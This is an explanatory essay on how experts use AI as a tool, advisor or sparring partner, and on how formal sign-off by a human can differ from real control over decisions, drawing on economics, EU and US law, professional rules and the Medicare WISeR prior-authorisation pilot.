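# AI as tool, advisor or sparring partner in expert work, and who holds the final say

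## The three roles and what it means to have the final say

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. An expert can use such a system in three ways. As a tool, the AI carries out a task the expert has defined, and the expert checks and uses the result. As an advisor, the AI recommends an answer to a question the expert must decide, and the expert accepts or rejects the recommendation. As a sparring partner, the AI challenges a position the expert has already formed, and the expert defends, revises or drops that position.

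The human formally decides in all three roles, so a hospital or law firm can write "a human makes the final decision" into its rules and comply whichever role the AI has. But the roles may differ greatly in how much thinking the human does and in how likely the human is to ever decide differently from the machine.

People often use AI for serious work. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes of the nine domains. About 24% of its conversations concerned matters such as contracts and regulatory filings, where an error would be severe and hard to undo.

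### One contract, three ways to use the AI

In an invented case, a company of eleven people writes control software for water pumps. A large water utility offers it a contract worth £400,000 a year. An indemnity clause requires the company to cover, without limit, the utility's losses from any claim arising from the software. The company has £2 million of liability insurance and asks its lawyer whether to sign.

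When the lawyer uses the AI as a tool, she decides for herself that the missing limit is the problem and what she needs from the AI. She asks it to find court decisions on unlimited indemnities and to draft a replacement clause that caps the company's liability at £2 million. She then opens the decisions to check that they exist and support the point, corrects the draft and writes the advice.

With the AI as an advisor, she uploads the contract and the insurance policy and asks whether the client should sign. The AI recommends against signing unless the utility accepts a cap, and gives its reasons. Her own work starts from that answer. She can test the reasons or look for considerations the AI missed, and then she accepts or rejects the recommendation.

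Sparring starts from a memo she has already written, which concludes that the client can sign because large claims over pump software are rare and the insurance would cover most of them. She gives the memo to the AI and asks it to argue the other side. The AI objects that many liability policies exclude obligations a company takes on by contract, so the £2 million may not be available for this clause. She had not looked at the exclusions. If the policy contains one like this, she revises or abandons the memo; otherwise she keeps her view.

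The lawyer has the formal right to decide what advice goes out under her name, and the client has the formal right to decide whether to sign. The AI has neither right in any version of the case.

### Who does the thinking, and who may act

Cognitive labour is the thinking a decision takes: framing the question, gathering evidence, generating options, weighing them, choosing and checking. Researchers who study automation have long split decisions into stages. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) draws on a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They pointed out that designers can automate each function to a different degree. A system can therefore do nearly all of the analysis and none of the choosing.

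Listing who does the work does not establish who may act on it. Zheng, Pan and Lan's 9A Framework, which describes research teams that mix people and AI agents, distinguishes the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn a contribution into a consequential decision. In their account, authority applies to particular actions, so a participant may have permission to propose but not to approve, or to execute but not to stop. For example, a "critic" agent in a team of AI systems may identify a problem but have no power to halt the work, because its title describes its function without specifying its rights. The framework is conceptual, and Zheng, Pan and Lan have not tested whether teams that use it make better decisions, but the distinction is easy to apply.

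*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who delegated both the coding and much of its technical review to AI agents. The agents could propose code, findings and lessons for later use. The operator alone controlled what entered production and what became a lasting part of the project's instructions, and she kept production data out of the agents' reach. She placed her control at the points where an output would become permanent or have consequences outside the project, instead of reading every line. This reduced her reading, but each time she added a reviewing agent, she also had to judge what it had looked at and what its verdict could support.

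The table applies both ideas to the indemnity clause. The upper rows list the stages of thinking, and the lower rows list the rights to act.

| | Tool | Advisor | Sparring partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Lawyer | Lawyer asks "sign or not?"; AI settles which considerations bear on it | Lawyer; AI may contest her framing |
| Gathering evidence | AI, within the search she defines | Mostly AI, from the documents she supplies | Lawyer, then AI looks for contrary evidence |
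| Generating options | Lawyer; AI words the option she picked | AI | Lawyer; AI may add options she missed |
| Weighing them | Lawyer | AI, then lawyer to the extent she reviews it | Lawyer, and again after the objections |
| Choosing | Lawyer | Lawyer, by accepting or rejecting | Lawyer, by defending, revising or dropping her view |
| Checking | Lawyer checks the AI's work | Lawyer checks the AI's reasoning | AI checks the lawyer's reasoning; she checks its objections |
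| May propose the advice | Lawyer | AI | Lawyer; AI may propose objections |
| May approve the advice | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| May stop the advice | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| May execute | AI runs the search and drafts; lawyer sends the advice; client signs | Lawyer sends; client signs | Lawyer sends; client signs |

The rows for approving and stopping are the same in every column, and a rule about human final decisions usually covers those rows. Almost all the differences between the roles are in the stages before approval, some of which only look clerical. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, counts interpreting and prioritising information as a form of delegated authority in its own right. Even in the tool role, if the AI's search returns eight court decisions and ranks the two most alarming ones last, it has affected the advice before the lawyer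 starts weighing them.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions send up. The same distinction applies to the contract case, even without AI. Only the client can sign, but a client who cannot understand an indemnity clause will usually do what the lawyer advises, and to that extent the lawyer controls whether the company signs.

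Their model shows how this happens. A principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who works for her, face several projects that look alike at the outset. At least one of them would do serious damage. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Let B be the principal's profit from the project that suits her best. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead instead, she can expect only a share α of that profit, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is then

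E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own effort. The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks the project she prefers. The second covers those in which she is uninformed, the agent is informed, and she approves whatever he proposes. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, although he never has the right to decide. Suppose the lawyer studies the clause closely enough to form her own view in one case out of five, and the AI has a well-founded recommendation in nine out of ten. The AI's recommendation then settles 72% of cases and the lawyer's own judgement 20%, although she signs all the advice that goes out.

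In this model, it is rational for an uninformed principal to approve the agent's proposal, because it benefits her on average, whereas choosing blindly might land her with the damaging project. This differs from automation bias, which means following a machine's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. The uninformed principal has no contrary judgement to suppress. Telling her to be more vigilant would do little unless she also had the time and means to inform herself.

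She also has less reason to investigate as the agent gets better. She sets her effort where its marginal cost equals (1 − α·e)·B. If α and e are both 0.5, the marginal return on that effort is 0.75·B; if both rise to 0.9, it falls to 0.19·B. The model therefore predicts that a lawyer will check less as the AI improves, which shifts real authority further toward the AI's output without changing anyone's formal rights.

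Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that leave a principal with less control in practice than she has formally. An overloaded principal has too many matters under her formal control to study each one. Urgency also weakens her control. They mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. The right to stop a project can also weaken over time. If reversing it after it has started costs money, the principal intervenes only when letting it run would lose more than that. The lawyer can withhold her advice on Monday at no cost, but once the client has announced the deal, correcting the advice is expensive, and she may let a moderate mistake stand.

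A language model is only partly like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. Their subordinate has interests of his own and works harder when he expects his proposals to be accepted, which is their main argument for giving him formal authority. That argument has little force here, because nothing suggests that an AI searches case law less thoroughly after a lawyer overrules it. Their subordinate also prefers to admit ignorance when he has learned nothing, but a language model can produce a fluent recommendation on the indemnity without having seen the policy exclusions. A lawyer who has not studied the matter may be unable to tell. The case for approving a recommendation without studying the matter is therefore weaker for a language model than for their subordinate.

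One variant of the model offers a partial remedy. In it, some proposals would harm the principal, but the agent can supply verifiable information, so she can refuse to approve anything until he discloses evidence that rules out the harmful project. The lawyer could likewise refuse to consider any recommendation to sign that does not quote the policy's relevant exclusions.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. He also adds a party missing from the 1997 model, the vendor, which trains the system toward certain values. The organisation can adjust only prompts and workflow, and the user only the question. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training on two-option business scenarios.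 The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate grounds to. If the same holds for legal questions, part of the control over the indemnity advice rests with a company that neither the lawyer nor the client has dealt with. The scenarios concerned management, so the size of the effect in law is unknown.

According to Zheng and colleagues, an approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be held responsible for an outcome she could not control.

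Anyone assigning a role therefore needs to know how far it moves real authority away from the human, who keeps formal authority. The model suggests that the advisor role should move it furthest, because the AI supplies the options and weighs them, and the lawyer's independent knowledge depends on how much she chooses to check. Sparring should move it less, since she has studied the clause before the AI produces anything, though a lawyer who gives way to every well-phrased objection would lose real authority there too. The danger in the tool role is narrower and harder to see, and comes mostly from what a search or a draft leaves out. These predictions are deduced from a theory about firms, and only observation of experts at work can confirm them.

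### Overlapping names for the roles

Researchers and product makers don't use these three labels consistently. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which language models supported human decisions, and identifies 17 recurring roles. Some fit the three labels easily. The "data processor" prepares material for a later decision, so it is a tool. The "counterargument" role, which usually requires the human to record a decision first, is a form of sparring. "Second opinion" is harder to place. In some of the studies the model received the human's view before it answered and in others it did not, so the name covers both an independent recommendation and a reaction to the human's view.

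The difference can affect the output. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 radiology reports and asked whether each showed a blood clot in the lungs. When they asked for a second opinion, the model gave significantly different answers depending on whether they told it that a doctor had found a clot or had found none. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% across the roles that called for a verdict. The test shows that the wording of a role changes a model's output, but no clinician took part, so it doesn't show what a doctor would then decide.

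Roles can also be combined, as they were in 48 of the 113 papers, sometimes in a planned sequence and sometimes as the need arose. Chappidi and colleagues mention commercial products that let users switch roles from a menu, including duck.ai, which offers settings such as editor and brainstorm partner, and venice.ai, whose modes include "critique" and "debate". *AI as a Sparring Partner* (Herrmann, 2026), a literature review, defines sparring as a mix of cooperation and challenge pitched at the user's level of skill. Herrmann found that some authors treat "coach" as a synonym for sparring partner and others treat it as a different role. He also notes that a system acting as teammate or teacher can become a sparring partner for a while and then return to its earlier role. The lawyer may use all three roles in an afternoon, asking for case law, then for a recommendation, then for the best argument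 against it. A record of "AI-assisted review" would not show which of the three shaped her advice.

Usage data support the view that AI's role changes from one conversation to the next. Shao and colleagues had a language model rate transcripts of exchanges on a five-step scale from AI acting alone to complete human control, and 72% fell in the category where the human leads and the AI assists. Within nearly every type of task, however, conversations covered the whole scale, so we can infer little about an AI's role from the fact that someone used it for a contract. Transcripts can also show who directed an exchange but not whether the user then followed the answer, so a lawyer counted in the 72% could have led throughout and still adopted every recommendation.

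Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects on principle to the common term "collaboration". He argues that it attributes personhood and agency to computer programs and takes credit from the people whose work the programs replay, especially the poorly paid workers who label training data. He points out that nobody speaks of surgeon–scalpel collaboration, and he would call AI a tool or an instrument. He uses "tool" to describe what AI is, so the word would cover all three roles described here, including the one in which the AI recommends an answer. His view is compatible with Aghion and Tirole's distinction, because the lawyer can lose real authority to a system that wants nothing, if its output settles what she advises.

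*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholarly work with an AI assistant, supports Sarkar's objection but keeps the word, arguing that the uneven division of labour becomes visible only when one examines the interaction as work. In one episode, the assistant ended a session by writing the sentence that should open the next one, and the participant used it to open his next three sessions.

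## Finding out who must decide and who will answer for it

Laws and professional rules limit which of the three roles an organisation can give an AI. They reserve some decisions to a human, and several also specify what that human must be able to do. Before a hospital or law firm picks a role for an AI, it should establish which decisions a person must make and who will be accountable for them, meaning who must justify them and bear the consequences. Accountability usually falls on whoever signs, even if the signer had little real authority over the outcome.

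### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products that already need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or helping judges to research and apply the law. The list doesn't cover a private lawyer who uses AI to advise a company on an indemnity clause.

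Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stop the system, and in any particular case they must be able to leave it unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Article names automation bias and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

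Nearly all of this concerns what overseers are able to do. A radiologist who can override a system but never forms her own view might still satisfy Article 14, so an organisation that wants independent judgement has to require more than the Act does.

One exemption depends on something close to the choice of role. Under Article 6, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it doesn't profile individuals and poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act's examples include narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, which resemble the tool role. They also include software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as it doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A sparring partner is meant to influence a completed assessment, so it could qualify only if the human really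 reconsiders. An advisor whose recommendation usually settles the matter would be hard to fit into any of the examples.

The Act originally applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which date applies to each type of system.

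### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, for laws that authorise such decisions and for explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

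European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. By that standard, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee merely presses a button between the software and the letter.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score for likelihood of repayment. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost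 every consumer whose score was too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because a lender that had only bought the score could not explain how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling depends on who has real authority and gives little weight to who holds the formal right to decide. When an organisation uses AI as an advisor on loans, job applicants or benefits, a recommendation can therefore become the legally relevant decision if staff almost always follow it. The Court did not specify what percentage of recommendations staff must follow for this to apply, and SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the ruling does not settle every case in which an employer follows its own software. Staff who examine each case carefully will usually agree with an accurate system, so frequent agreement does not by itself show that they are deferring to it. To show that its staff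 decide, an organisation will need records of what they examined and of the cases in which they did not follow the recommendation.

### What a doctor must be able to review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA explains the limits of the exemption in guidance last revised in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that looks for tumours on a scan is a device regardless of how the radiologist uses it. Exempt software can display or analyse other medical information and make recommendations to a health professional.

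The last condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results, and point out when relevant patient information is missing. Urgency counts against the exemption, because a doctor with a few minutes to act is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

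The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a set of options, as outside the exemption. Under the 2026 revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An exempt program can therefore act as a plain advisor, and the doctor's ability to review its reasons matters more. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because the model can write a persuasive explanation that differs from whatever actually produced the recommendation.

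The exemption determines which software the FDA supervises. It doesn't show whether doctors review the reasons, and it doesn't excuse a doctor who follows bad advice.

### Lawyers, judges and engineers

Professional rules bind the individual expert. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association explains how its model rules apply to generative AI. A lawyer must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, protect client confidences and check its output, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. She can't hand over her professional judgement. She should also consult the client when the AI's output will influence a significant decision, and the opinion's examples are predicting how a lawsuit will end and selecting a jury. On that reasoning, a lawyer who asks an AI whether the pump-software company should sign its contract has more to tell the client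 than one who asks it to tidy the wording of a clause. The opinion is advisory, and states and courts set the binding rules.

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities in court. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had used AI to do the research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the same duty applies when they rely on someone else's research. It warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

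Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The judiciary's AI guidance, revised in October 2025, accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work but recommends against using it for legal analysis. This comes close to letting judges use AI only as a tool, not as an advisor. The older and more general code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans unless they are competent to judge them and the plans were prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who only approves a finished design from an AI would struggle to meet the second condition.

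All these rules make the professional accountable, but none gives her an extra hour to check. That depends on her employer.

### A Chinese proposal that ties duties to the type of AI

Most legal schemes classify AI by risk. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) argues that doctors also need a classification based on how much the AI decides and how far it changes their relationship with patients. China's Civil Code already requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and other special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. The Code doesn't specify what doctors must say about an AI that took part. Zhang's proposed classification, which is not Chinese law, has four types, each with its own role for the doctor, duty to inform and division of liability.

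| Type of medical AI | Doctor's role | What the patient should be told | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as speech-to-text for records | Makes the decision and checks the output | At most, a routine mention that AI assists | Doctor |
| Advisor, such as software that assesses brain scans after a stroke | Reviews each suggestion, then adopts or rejects it | That AI took part, how uncertain it is, and why the doctor followed or rejected it | Doctor for the clinical decision; developer for defects in the algorithm |
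| Collaborative, such as a system that predicts crises in intensive care and proposes treatment | Supervises the process and explains it | How human and AI reach a decision together, and what remains uncertain | Largely the patient, if properly informed; developer and hospital for a sound process |
| Autonomous, such as a surgical robot working within set limits | Authorises in advance, watches, takes over if needed | That the AI will act on its own; the patient must specifically authorise this | Developer first if the AI exceeds the authorisation; otherwise mainly the patient, with the developer liable according to fault |

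The table follows the principle that a doctor's responsibility should rise with her control over the decision and fall as the algorithm becomes harder to understand. This works well for the first two types. A doctor who unknowingly signs a record garbled by speech-to-text software could have caught the error by reading it. If a stroke system has a defect that no careful reviewer could have found, the developer is better placed to answer for it. The duty to record why she adopted or rejected each suggestion would also leave evidence of whether the doctor had considered it.

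Zhang's account of the collaborative type is much less convincing. In Zhang's example, an intensive care system at a hospital in Tianjin proposes a treatment, and a pump delivers the drug once the doctor confirms. Zhang holds that the doctor no longer has the final say, even though she confirms the treatment, and that responsibility passes to the patient who has received a full explanation. But patients in intensive care are often unable to weigh an explanation of how an opaque system works with their doctor. Zhang's view would make them bear the consequences of a decision over which they had very little real authority.

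Zhang's tool category is also narrower than the tool role described here. It covers software with predictable outputs and no independent judgement, whereas a language model makes many small choices when it searches for evidence or drafts a report. Zhang has no category for sparring. An AI that objects to a diagnosis would probably count as an advisor, since it generates clinical suggestions, and the doctor would then have to record why she dismissed its objections.

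### Accountable for a decision the AI made

The law may assign a decision to one person even though someone or something else makes it in practice. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI or other automated decision systems: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work involved scheduling, recruitment or similar management systems. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. They then compared who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong.

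They found three arrangements. For the doctors, the AI was an assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, while the doctors kept both the decision and the accountability. The doctors wanted help with checking, and one radiologist wanted to know when a scan's quality, or its difference from the training data, made the software less reliable.

In the banks, the system was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain its decisions to customers. One banker said customers asked her why they had been refused. She hadn't made the decision, but she had to help them work out what to do next. A loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers and could only apologise. Two branch managers described refusals involving bankruptcies caused by medical insurance problems or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that these refusals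 missed something important, but the system gave them few ways to add that context or change the result.

In the management cases, the AI's output became the expected course of action. Someone came in to check whether restaurant workers were following the scheduling system. A recruiting director's system formally only recommended candidates, but his team nearly always started from its recommendation. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," and anyone who disagreed had to explain why.

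His case is the most useful of the 16 for anyone assigning roles. His system was formally described as an advisor, but Lee and colleagues classed it as a manager because disagreeing with it carried a burden that agreeing did not. An organisation could turn an advisor into a manager without changing the software, by asking staff to write a justification every time they override it.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the problem of workers remaining accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. Their 16 interviews show that this happens and how it feels to the people involved, but they can't show how common it is. Each role was also studied in only one field, so the differences between assistants and arbiters could partly come from differences between hospitals and banks.

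The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a related pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were used to flying with extensive automation, suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public accounts concentrated on their mistakes.

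Elish was writing mainly about accidents, while the bank employees absorbed complaints on ordinary working days. In both situations the organisation benefits from having a person to answer for the system. In 2021 guidance that Zhang discusses, the World Health Organization likewise warned that doctors could become scapegoats for technical decisions beyond their control, and recommended that developers, hospitals and regulators share responsibility with them. A rule that a human makes the final decision can therefore protect the patient if that person has the means to decide, but otherwise it can protect the vendor instead.

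Lee and colleagues suggest that before deploying AI, organisations decide where in the chain of decisions it will be used, who will be accountable for its output, and what workers will need as a result. For example, a bank that lets software refuse loans should give its staff reasons they can pass on to customers and a way to reopen a case.

### A promise of human review in Medicare

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is testing such a promise on a large scale. It has rarely required approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began the WISeR pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, covering more than a dozen services such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors must either ask for approval first or have the claim reviewed before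 payment. Six private companies use AI to do the reviews and earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay.

According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, and technology alone cannot refuse a request. Approvals can be automatic, so human review is concentrated on the decisions that could deprive a patient of care. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the clinician's task as confirming that the request does not meet the coverage criteria, and sets no minimum time for doing so.

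The pilot also contains a second human step, in which people plainly have no say over the outcome. Medicare's regular claims contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but the pilot's rules require them to follow the reviewing company's determination. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined whether CMS should have submitted the pilot's founding notice to Congress. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that CMS should have done so, and that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The companies use both clinicians and software, and GAO's analysis doesn't establish which of the two decides.

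In Texas, the reviewing company approved about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures reported in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, the later stage approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first, which suggests that doctors were not simply endorsing the software. Some of those later approvals may have resulted from new documents rather than a fresh judgement. In Oklahoma, the head of the reviewing company told Think Global Health, an online magazine, that it approved 88% of requests immediately and that a physician and a nurse reviewed the rest and approved many of them.

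People inside the pilot disagree about who decides. Think Global Health reports that an unnamed engineer at one of the companies claimed CMS employees make the final determinations. That claim conflicts with GAO's reading of the rules and with CMS's own description.

Patients have seen little of the promised reviewer. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, was refused a steroid injection three times. He learned only at the third refusal that AI had been involved, and he was outraged that no person seemed to be at the other end. A clinician may have reviewed all three refusals, but any such review was invisible to Magnuson, whom it was meant to protect. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that a 65-year-old cattle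 farmer in Oklahoma, who had received spinal injections for years, spent ten hours on the road for one of them because his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval.

Doctors and hospitals complain about the reasons given for refusals as well as the delays. Hospitals in Washington told their state association that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked a clear rationale, according to Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot. A wound-care team interviewed by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, said it received an inaccurate reason for one refusal. These complaints matter more than delays for judging the human review, because a clinician who had read the file should usually be able to state an accurate reason.

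CMS's own records confirm part of this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the agency and obtained about 1,000 pages. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, against a target of 72 hours, and that two companies had issued more than 20,000 refusals in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and its pattern of refusals. Another company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it in late February. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS later took formal corrective action against Virtix for late decisions, not for the accuracy of its AI, as the law firm Parker Poe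 (2026) points out.

CMS responds on its website to the general criticism that companies paid for refusals will refuse too much. It says it audits their determinations and reduces payment for inaccurate or late ones. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, at the company's expense. A company earns only one payment per patient for a given service, and none if the refusal is overturned on appeal. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, and the letters show that it has threatened to do so. The financial penalty for poor quality looks mild by comparison, since EFF found in a CMS reporting guide that low scores cut payments by only 5–10%.

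The pilot reduced spinal steroid injections by about 15% relative to other states in its first six months, and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA* (October 2026), as summarised by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Experts consider these services low-value for many patients, so some of the reduction may be what CMS wanted. The figures don't show whether the injections avoided were unnecessary or ones that a patient like Magnuson needed, and Hanson notes that the letters don't show patients losing necessary care either.

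On this evidence, CMS did a poor job of keeping its promise on speed and explanation. It is still unclear whether the clinicians' reviews have substance. The Texas figures suggest that at least some do, but the blank letters and unclear reasons suggest that others may not. To find out, CMS would have to publish how many refusals each clinician handles in a day, what they see, and how often they overturn the software.

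### Questions to ask about a human sign-off

An organisation can ask the same things about its own arrangements, before it assigns a role and again once the work is under way.

- How much time does the reviewer have for each decision? A clinician who must handle 120 refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including reading the file.
- What evidence does she see? She needs the underlying documents, such as the scan or the insurance policy, and the reasons for the AI's output. A summary written by the same AI is not an independent check on it.
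- Could she have decided the case competently without the AI? If she lacks the training, or has never handled such a case herself, she can confirm that an answer looks reasonable but will often miss one that is wrong.
- Can she refuse without penalty? It is worth finding out what happened to the last person who overrode the system, whether disagreement takes more paperwork than agreement, and whether anyone's pay or targets depend on her answer.

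## Giving AI the role of a tool

An expert who uses AI as a tool should find those questions easier to answer than one who takes its advice, because she has decided what she needs before the AI produces anything. How much of that advantage she keeps depends on how she hands over the task and how closely she checks the result.

### Setting up the task

The lawyer with the pump-software client has already decided that the question is the missing limit on the indemnity. She then gives the AI a bounded task, such as finding appeal decisions since 2010 on uncapped indemnities between companies, excluding consumer contracts. She requires a citation and a supporting passage for each decision, along with a list of the searches the AI ran. She checks the results against these requirements and uses only what meets them.

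The standard matters because models rarely report what a checker needs unless instructed to. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, gave AI agents ten small programming tasks, sometimes as an ordinary request and sometimes as a written contract. The contract listed the objective, what was out of scope, which files and commands the agent could use, what evidence it had to return and the conditions for accepting the work. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, so the contract made no difference to correctness. But 80% of the reports under a contract stated the work's known limitations, and none of the others did. Only the four runs whose instructions required a section on remaining risks included one. The reviewers rated the evidence higher under a contract, but they were language models, so the study doesn't show that a human would have found the work easier to check.

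*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and makes precise verification a condition of delegating a task. Under this condition, the lawyer could delegate "find the citation for this decision" but not "find everything relevant", because she cannot precisely verify that nothing is missing.

### What checking costs

Using AI as a tool shifts the expert's work from producing to verifying. An AI can produce a literature review or an analysis in moments, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking it may mean reading the original sources or reproducing the result, even when the output turns out to be sound. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for the lawyer's research and her replacement clause.

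| | Without AI | AI returns 12 decisions | AI returns 5 decisions | AI returns 5, and she also searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the AI and waiting | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Searching | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Reading decisions, 8 minutes each | 40 | 96 | 40 | 40 |
| Drafting or correcting the clause | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **125** | **131** | **75** | **130** |

She needs 125 minutes working alone. Instructing the AI takes 20 minutes, so the tool saves 105 minutes before she checks anything. But it returns twelve decisions, which she has a professional duty to check. Reading them and correcting the draft takes 111 minutes, so she finishes six minutes later than without AI. If she asks for only the five most relevant decisions, she saves 50 minutes.

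The last column shows what it takes to find out whether the AI missed anything. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a binding decision that the AI failed to find. The lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up. Nothing in the output points to a missing decision, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work. In the example, this second search uses up the entire saving. Williams cites a New York judge who named filings that ignore controlling appeal decisions as a major problem with AI-generated documents.

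Some tools reduce the amount an expert has to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, found that when a tool gives no signal of confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping any of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share of output needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted rate in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error limit. In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) predicts that cheaper drafting will increase the number of court filings, so there would be more to check even if each filing contained fewer errors.

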